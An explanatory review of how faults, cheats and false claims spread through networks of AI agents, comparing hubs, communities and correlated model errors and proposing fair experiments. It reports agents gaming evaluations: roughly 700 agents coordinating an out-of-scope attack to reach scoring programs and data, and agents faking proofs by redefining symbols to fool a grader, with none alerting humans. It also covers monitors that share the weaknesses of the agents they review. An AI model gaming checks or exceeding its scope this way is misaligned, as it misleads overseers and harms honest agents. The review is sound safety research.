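Published message counts range from about 63,000 to 1.2 million because they cover different things. A board entry could hold only a short text, so agents split each file across many entries. The table uses the categories that Wijk and colleagues report.

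| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 1.2 million | All entries with the board's usual prefix, up to 19 July |
| 1.05 million | The entries among these that were fragments of about 5,900 files |
| 63,363 | Questions, answers, ideas and results, up to 13 July |
| 70,288 | The same, plus coordination messages and automatic logs |
| 75,449 | The same, plus 5,161 complete or partial files |

Their headline figure of over 70,000 messages and files is therefore the most useful measure of how much the agents communicated. Automatic sorting left about 75,000 entries uncategorized, most of them probably file fragments.

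Wijk and colleagues report that about 700 of 1,200 agents (58%) joined the attack. They also report a figure of over 90%, but it covers only the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. The 1,200 also include agents that arrived later.

### Was joining the attack contagious?

Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July, after one agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face and another confirmed that it worked. Some of the agents' written reasoning suggests peer influence. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another that hesitated until a message on the board told it to go ahead.

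But most of the agents already wanted the same thing. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive for each. It found that 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that none of its models had ever solved, which made up only 22% of the test. The board therefore brought together agents that were stuck in the same way.

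Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, similarly concludes that it's unclear how strongly the agents influenced one another, because they were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

We also can't tell from the incident how many participating peers an agent needed to see before it joined. A newcomer to the board could see the activity of hundreds of agents at once. The jump from 20% to 90% could be explained by threshold spread or by agents responding independently to a discovery that made the attack look worthwhile.

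Some agents themselves became hubs. One sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that led back to it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the attack's main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. Because many ordinary agents stopped too, the drop is not clear evidence that removing hubs stops a cascade.

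Agents also posted objections on the board. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset, another vetoed it and the first complied. A few agents refused to take part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

The investigators' records cover a little over 90% of the activity on the main board between 7 and 13 July. Agents also communicated elsewhere, though probably much less. These gaps are too small to change the overall picture, but the motives are less certain because the investigators had little time to check the AI system's classifications by hand.

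### A library of false proofs

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical statements. The design let the agents message one another, post on a public board and read a shared library. The system added a proof to the library whenever an automatic grader accepted it.

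In the first hour, the agents proved 37 of the statements. One agent then discovered that it could make a statement trivially true by redefining its symbols, and the grader did not detect this. Other agents found the false proofs in the library, worked out the method and reused it. Less than half an hour later, the agents had "proved" all 34 remaining statements.

Only 14 agents cheated, but as many as 34 of the library's 71 solutions (48%) could have been false, because the library included accepted proofs and left out failed honest attempts. Under a share threshold, sound neighbours provide protection, but a store that keeps only successes removes it by leaving out most of their work. Such a store also marks every false proof as accepted, and Vaid's coding agents readily copied accepted cheats. Five of the 14 agents that cheated had refused at first. After others had cheated without consequences,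 one agent reasoned that the threat of punishment "now appears to be a bluff".

Another 24 agents objected. One audited the library and warned three colleagues, while others posted public warnings, staged a boycott or asked the organisers to reopen the problems. They could not stop the cheats, because each problem stayed locked to the first agent whose proof the grader accepted and nobody was monitoring the complaints channel.

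The remaining 62 agents never noticed the cheating and kept working on honest proofs until no problems were left. The fault therefore harmed agents that had not adopted it. Counting only the faulty agents, 14% of the total, would understate the loss, because the cheating left honest agents none of the problems that were still open when it began.

The Next Web argues that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating and would only have removed the audit. This is partly right, because the first agent found the flaw by itself. But other agents learned the method from the library, so delaying new entries until someone had checked them could have slowed the copying without silencing the agents that objected. The cheating also occurred in other runs, but The Next Web gives no figures for them.

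### Moltbook has both communities and hubs

A network can have both communities and hubs. One example is Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that launched in January 2026. Agents post in topic forums and comment on one another's posts. For *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) collected posts and comments from 15,083 accounts during the site's first twelve days.

They first linked any two agents that had posted in the same forum. This produced about 32 million links among 10,191 agents, or 62% of all possible pairs, mainly because so many had posted in one general forum. When they left out every forum with more than 100 members, the network split into 99 communities that the general forum's links had hidden. The division was strong, with a modularity of 0.90, which means that the share of links inside communities was 0.90 higher than random linking would produce.

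However, the division applies only to the 804 agents, 8% of those that had posted, that remained after the large forums were removed. Agents that post in the same forum also don't necessarily read one another.

Comments are better evidence that an agent has read a post. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) linked agents through comments and replies and found a sparse network with prominent hubs and clustered neighbourhoods. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) compared Moltbook with random networks in which each agent had the same number of links as it had on the site. Moltbook had substantially higher modularity, so its hubs alone don't explain its communities. The hubs mostly interacted with agents that had few links.

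*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a modularity of only 0.352 and describes the communities as relatively weak. This is compatible with the figure of 0.90, which applies only after the large forums have been removed. In the less divided network, two agents were 3.44 steps apart on average, so a fault could cross it through a short chain of agents.

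*MoltGraph* (2026) followed 11,874 agents on the site for 30 days and measured betweenness, which is high for agents that lie on many of the shortest paths between others. In the network of agents, the top 1% held 46% of all betweenness but only about 10–12% of the links, so fewer agents connected different parts of the site than the number of links alone would suggest. Protecting the agents with the most neighbours could therefore miss some that carry faults between communities.

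These studies describe the site's structure, but none followed a planted fault through it. Their data also have large gaps. Price and colleagues had 20,040 posts by 8 February, while the dataset that Li and colleagues used contained 122,438 by 4 February, so Price and colleagues probably missed most of the site. Humans may have operated some accounts. Agents that read a post without commenting do not appear in the data, so any network built from comments understates how many agents a faulty post could reach.

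### Failing together without a link

Communities can fail together even if they share no bridge, board or file. Copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to have similar thresholds for the same fault, so a document that misleads one copy may mislead them all. Agents can also drift in the same direction without contact, as the isolated agents studied by Fadel and colleagues did. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) attributes the danger to the weakness that all members share rather than to any one weak member.

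Suppose ten communities with no links between them receive the same misleading document, and each has a 10% chance of failing. All ten fail about once in ten billion cases if their weaknesses are independent, but once in ten cases if they have the same weakness, even though the average loss is one community either way.

Real agents probably fall between responding alike and responding independently. In a simple model, all communities respond alike with probability ρ and independently otherwise, so ρ is the correlation between any two communities' responses.

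| Correlation ρ | Average number that fail | Chance that at least five fail | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.00000001% |
| 0.40 | 1 | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| 0.68 | 1 | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two middle values come from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), which measured correlations between agents' errors on 50 forecasting questions of 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models. The table only illustrates what correlations of this size could do, because the paper measured forecasting errors rather than successful attacks. The chances also depend on how the correlation arises. If the risk of failure varied smoothly from one document to the next, a correlation of 0.40 could mean a 0.6% chance of losing all ten communities instead of 4%, which would still be about 60 million times the chance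 with independent weaknesses.

Correlated errors also limit what extra agents add as checks on one another. If n agents have errors with correlation ρ, together they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are worth 1.4, and ten different models with a correlation of 0.40 are worth 2.2. However many agents join, the result stays below 1/ρ, or about 1.5 for the copies and 2.5 for the different models. In the forecasting study, a group of ten honest copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent.

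Identical agents also make escapes from a community rarer but much larger. In the earlier example of a community with four bridges, each with an independent 10% chance of carrying the fault, the fault stayed inside 66% of the time. If the agents at the far ends always respond alike, it stays inside 90% of the time and crosses all four bridges the other 10%. It can then continue through further communities of the same agents. The chance that it crosses three bridges in a row is 10% if the agents respond alike, compared with 0.1% if they respond independently.

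Some of the measured correlation may not come from shared training. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that two models may agree more than expected because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. A document that would fool almost any model is as dangerous to a group of agents as one that exploits a flaw in a particular model, but using several models would help only against the second.

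Even then, the benefit may be smaller than one would expect from the number of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among models from the same company and among larger models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can overstate diversity. Smaller models trained to imitate a larger one can also inherit its weaknesses. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture* therefore proposes measuring a set of models by the smallest number of different attacks that would compromise nearly all of them. If one attack is enough, dividing the agents into communities offers little protection when that attack reaches every community from outside.

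The same problem affects agents that monitor others. Anderson recommends using a different model for monitoring, ideally one from another model family. In the Hugging Face attack, about 95% of the agents ran on one internal OpenAI model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts and found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. Other models might have done the same, but using one that took part in the attack makes a shared weakness harder to rule out.

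## What containment costs and what a fair comparison holds equal

A network without links contains every fault because no agent reads another's work, but its agents also gain nothing from working together. The links that carry faults also carry corrections, missing facts and right answers, so a layout that spreads fewer faults is better only if its agents still do their work about as well.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) shows why a comparison needs to measure both safety and usefulness. In its web-browsing tests of systems based on GPT-4o, a single agent completed 10% of the harmful tasks and 93% of the harmless ones. A coordinator with two specialised workers completed 38% and 95%, which made it far less safe but about as useful. A coordinator whose one worker reported back after every action completed 3% and 93%. Both teams were star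 networks, so the difference between them came from how they divided the work.

On desktop tasks, the same kinds of system completed only 2–9% of the harmful tasks, but they also completed at most 2% of the harmless ones, so they may have lacked the ability to do either. These tests concern malicious users rather than spreading faults, but a network that seems to contain errors also needs to be checked for whether it can complete ordinary tasks.

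### The price of a narrow passage

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates that each extra layer of agents loses about 46% of the findings passed to it. In the model, agents at the bottom collect findings, and each layer above summarises what it receives and passes the summary up. The estimate combines two figures. In records of real research agents, an agent that received a single search result mentioned it in its next step 57% of the time. In a separate set of records, about one in sixteen briefs from one agent to another went wrong.

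By He's formula, a single agent that reads 400 findings keeps about 30 of them, while a two-layer team keeps about 16. But the team's top agent reads 20 summaries instead of 400 findings, so there are far fewer chances for an error to reach it. The 57% comes from agents reading their own search results, so the loss may differ when one agent summarises for another.

Better models may not make up for a missing path. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, switching to another model fixed at most 4.5% of the failed runs, while switching to the flat layout fixed 19–27%.

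### How many neighbours a reliable answer needs

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, ask whether the same network can be both reliable and safe. They measure reliability with a simple vote. Each agent has its own view on a yes-or-no question, which is right with probability p. It reads one view from each of its d neighbours and goes with the majority of all d + 1 views. If the views are independent and d + 1 is odd, the majority is right with probability

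Q = Σ_{m > (d+1)/2} C(d + 1, m) pᵐ (1 − p)ᵈ⁺¹⁻ᵐ

An agent that is right 65% of the time alone (p = 0.65) is right 76% of the time with four neighbours, 83% with eight and 90% with sixteen. A 90% target therefore requires at least sixteen neighbours per agent.

The assumption that errors are independent is unlikely to hold for AI agents. If their errors had a correlation of 0.40, as different models' errors did in the study of forecasting markets, seventeen views would be equivalent to only about 2.3 independent ones. Even three independent views reach only 72% accuracy. More links could then spread more faults without making the answers reliable enough.

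### When a false claim dies out

The safety requirement uses the network's largest eigenvalue, ρ. Suppose every agent has a positive number, and each number is then replaced with the sum of the neighbours' numbers. In a connected network, only one set of proportions makes every number grow by the same factor, and that factor is ρ. If the numbers are amounts of faulty output, ρ is how fast the fault would multiply if every link passed all of it on.

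If every agent in a clique of five starts with the number 1, each agent's number becomes 4, the sum of its four neighbours' numbers, so ρ is 4. If the centre of a star of seventeen starts with 4 and each outer agent with 1, the centre becomes 16 and each outer agent becomes 4. Every number again grows fourfold, so ρ is also 4. In general, ρ is n − 1 for a clique of n agents and √(n − 1) for a star.

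The clique calculation works for any network in which every agent has k neighbours, so ρ is k whether or not the network has communities.

Let q be the probability that an agent adopts the false claim after reading it, and τ the average number of times a faulty agent exposes each neighbour to the claim before it is corrected. A new false claim dies out if

R = q × τ × ρ < 1

This is the early-growth condition of Xie and colleagues in another form, with q × τ in place of β/δ.

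### Whether both requirements can hold

The largest eigenvalue is at least the average number of neighbours, so if every agent needs at least sixteen neighbours, R is at least 16qτ. R equals this minimum when every agent has exactly sixteen neighbours, and is higher in a network with hubs and the same average. The table applies this bound to Niu and colleagues' example of 32 agents with τ = 0.12.

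| Chance of adopting the claim after reading it | R with 16 neighbours each | R if everyone reads everyone | Networks that are both reliable and safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 0.62 | All with at least 16 neighbours per agent |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 1.24 | Those that also have ρ below 25 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 2.48 | None |

This seems to count against hubs only because agents read one another just once. Suppose the centre of a star of seventeen agents reads the sixteen others, takes the majority view and sends it back to them. Every agent is then right 90% of the time, with sixteen links and a ρ of 4. A clique of seventeen reaches the same accuracy in one step, but has 136 links and a ρ of 16. However, the star does worse in the worst case, because its outer agents accept whatever the centre tells them.

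R = 1 is also not a sharp boundary in a small network. Niu and colleagues simulated 21,000 cascades among 32 agents and counted an outbreak when at least seven agents repeated the claim. With a one-in-three chance of adoption, outbreaks occurred in 5% of runs when agents had sixteen neighbours (R = 0.64) and in 20% when they had thirty (R = 1.20).

### Why density matters less when messages are limited

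So far, every link has carried the same number of messages, so an agent with more readers has sent more. Suppose instead that a faulty agent sends b messages in total and divides them equally among its d readers. The expected number of successful messages is

d × (b/d) × q = bq

Niu and colleagues prove that the number of readers then cancels out, so R is bq for every layout in which each agent has at least one reader, including a star. This supports the idea, untested in the simulations of Passaro and colleagues, that limiting how often a hub communicates would weaken an attack from it.

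However, cascades can differ even when early growth is equal. With b = 1.8 and a two-in-three chance of adoption, R was 1.2 at every density, but the share of runs with an outbreak ranged from 16% to 28%. A limit on messages helps only if each message has one reader, whereas many agents can read a post on a shared board.

### A test with six agents

Niu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with six copies of grok-4.3. They wrote 36 fictional tasks, each with two possible answers. Each agent had a private source that gave the right answer, with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%. One planted agent reported the wrong answer to its neighbours with a stated reliability of 80%, and any agent that adopted this answer passed it on in the same way. The researchers followed the first step of the cascade in all 36 tasks and the whole cascade in 12.

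| Neighbours per agent | Neighbours of the planted agent that adopted its answer | Share of the other five agents that ever adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

A third of the planted agent's neighbours adopted the wrong answer in every layout. In all 420 decisions, the model followed the source with the higher stated reliability. Only the two agents whose own sources were rated 74% and 78% reliable adopted the wrong answer. With four neighbours per agent, the wrong answer already reached every agent that would accept it, so the last few links did not spread it further.

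We can calculate every figure in the table from this rule without running the model. The experiment therefore confirms that extra links expose more agents, but it does not show how readily agents believe a false claim without a reliability score. It also does not measure how much the extra links improved the answers.

### Moderately sparse networks

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured the trade-off between containing errors and spreading correct answers. Six GPT-3.5 agents answered questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The researchers made one agent give a wrong answer on 500 questions the team had answered correctly, and checked whether the team's answer became wrong. They also gave one agent the right answer on 500 questions the team had answered incorrectly,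 and checked whether the team's answer became right. They repeated both tests as they removed links at random from a fully connected team until only a chain was left.

The chain scored up to 19% lower than the fully connected team on spreading errors, but the fully connected team scored 10.5% higher than the chain on spreading right answers. Accuracy was highest at moderate sparsity, between these two extremes.

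These scores understate the effect of density because they give less weight to agents with many neighbours. If all agents in a layout were equally influential, the fully connected team would have passed on about 2.2 times as many errors as the chain and about twice as many right answers. Removing links would then reduce the spread of right answers almost as much as the spread of errors. The value of removing them depends on whether an agent that disagrees with its team is more often wrong or right.

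The accuracy figures for particular layouts are only modest evidence for moderate sparsity. In a later test with GPT-4o agents, a random layout scored 84.3% on MMLU, a chain 83.0%, a fully connected team 82.4% and a single agent 80.4%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 153 questions, which would mean the random layout beat the fully connected team by three questions. Across six tests, the gap was wider, with the random layout averaging 85.3% and the fully connected team 82.2%, but the chain was close behind the random layout at 84.5%.

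Sparse layouts were not always safer. When Shen and colleagues put hostile instructions into one agent's prompt, simple layouts such as chains and trees had losses of up to 11.8%. One possible reason is that an agent in a chain reads only one other agent's messages, so no other messages dilute a bad one.

### Communities when every link has a value

Shen and colleagues varied the number of links but not their grouping. *Network Formation in the Presence of Contagious Risk*, by Blume, Easley and colleagues, uses a theoretical model to compare separate cliques with random networks. Every link gives an agent the same fixed benefit. Agents sometimes fail on their own, and each failure spreads along each link with probability p. A failed agent loses its benefits and incurs a penalty.

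Failures stay small as long as each agent has fewer than about 1/p links, where p is the chance that a link transmits a failure. If p is 5%, that limit is about 20 links. Above it, the links that would transmit a failure join many agents into one large cluster. In a very large random network, some agent in the cluster almost always fails by itself, and the rest of the cluster fails with it. In a clique, an agent is in danger only if it belongs to the clique's own cluster and an agent in that cluster fails by itself. In the case that Blume and colleagues worked out, if the cluster includes 10% of the agents, each agent's risk is about 10% in the random network and about 1% in the clique.

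Unlike agents in a random network, agents in separate cliques can therefore have slightly more than 1/p links each and still gain from the extra ones. This favors communities when the networks compared are equally useful, but the advantage is small and applies to single-contact spread. The model also treats links within and between teams as equally useful, so cliques lose nothing by being cut off. That would rarely be true of agents that need one another's results.

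### How to read a reproduction number

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* compares a network with hubs to four others, using attacked teams of six agents. It reports a reproduction number for false claims, which is meant to be the number of further false claims that each one causes. The number is 0.86 for a ring, 1.01 for a random network, 1.07 for a small-world network, 1.13 for a fully connected network and 1.21 for a scale-free network, which has hubs. These figures alone don't establish that hubs turned a fault that would have died out into one that sustains itself.

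This number calls for caution because it depends partly on how many neighbours the agents have. It is the sum of the adoption probabilities over all links, divided by the number of agents, so it equals the average number of neighbours multiplied by the average probability per link. In a two-way ring, each agent has two neighbours, so 0.86 means a probability of 0.43 per link.

The paper does not report how many links the scale-free network had. With eight links, agents would have 2.67 neighbours on average, and the ring's probability of 0.43 per link would give 1.15. Most of the difference would come from the extra links. With only five links, the fewest that can connect six agents, the probability per link would have to be 0.73, and something other than extra links would have to explain the increase.

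An average like this also doesn't depend on where the links are. A six-agent star and a six-agent chain both have five links, so they would get the same reproduction number if every link were equally likely to pass on a claim. But the largest eigenvalue is 2.24 for the star and 1.80 for the chain.

The teams mixed three models, and the results could also depend on which one ran the hub and where the attack started, but the paper reports neither. Teams made up entirely of GPT-5.3 had a reproduction number of 1.22, compared with 0.92 for teams of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a gap almost as large as the one between the scale-free network and the ring. The paper also does not report each layout's accuracy without an attack, so we cannot tell whether the ring was as useful as the other layouts.

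The number is also an unreliable threshold. False claims should die out when it is below 1, but on the ring their rate rose by 18% over five rounds, perhaps because agents kept making new errors. On the scale-free network, the rate rose by 45%. The difference between the two networks was statistically significant, with 100 runs for each layout, but the experiment cannot show that hubs caused it.

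### A fair test of communities against hubs

Many such comparisons are unfair because the networks have different numbers of links. This is true of the comparison between the star and the cliques of sixteen agents, and of the one between fully connected groups and communities in the study by Fadel and colleagues. A fair test could use three networks of 120 agents with 360 links each.

| Network | Neighbours per agent | Arrangement of links |
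|---|---|---|
| Communities | 6 | Twelve groups of ten, with 36 bridges |
| Hubs | 44 for six hubs, 4 for the other 114 agents | Random |
| Neither | 6 | Random |

Comparing the third network with the first shows the effect of communities, and comparing it with the second shows the effect of hubs. All three networks should use the same models, instructions and roles.

A comparison can give both networks the same number of messages in two ways. If every link carries one message in each direction per round, each network carries 720 messages per round, and a hub sends 44 of them. If every agent sends six messages per round, the total is also 720, but a hub sends no more than any other agent. Both versions are worth running because the danger from hubs may depend on this choice.

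Before planting faults, the researchers should check that all three networks succeed equally often at the same task. The task has to require information from other groups, or isolation will appear to have no downside. If one network does worse, they could give it more rounds or move some of its links, as long as the totals stay equal across the networks. They should also plant correct answers, as Shen and colleagues did, and measure how far these spread.

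Faults should start at random agents in some runs and at the best-connected agents in others. Every agent in the community network has six neighbours, so an attacker there can't pick targets by number of connections and might instead target agents on bridges between groups or several members of one group. The fairest worst-case test starts faults at the same number of agents in each network and uses simulations to find the most damaging starting positions.

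The test also needs faults with different thresholds, because the result could depend on which threshold is chosen. If agents fail when 15% of their neighbours are faulty, one faulty neighbour is enough for every agent except the hubs. At 20%, one is enough for an agent with four neighbours but not for an agent with six, so a single fault can spread only in the hub network. At 30%, every agent needs at least two. Researchers could use an accepted cheat as the fault that spreads easily and a doubtful claim as the one that spreads less easily, after measuring how agents with 4, 6 and 44 neighbours respond to each.

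Finally, each condition needs many runs. *Network Formation under Random Attack and Probabilistic Spread* (2019) proves that in networks that a few cuts cannot split, an attack almost always destroys either nearly everything or nearly nothing. An average loss of 10% could then mean that one run in ten ended in total failure, so researchers should report the whole range of outcomes. They would need about 430 runs for each type of network, ideally with a newly drawn network each time, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% rate of global cascades from a 10% rate. With ten rounds per run, that is about 1.5 million agent decisions for each combination of fault and starting position. To reduce that number, researchers could simulate most runs from measured response curves and check a sample with real agents, as Baumann and Starnini did.
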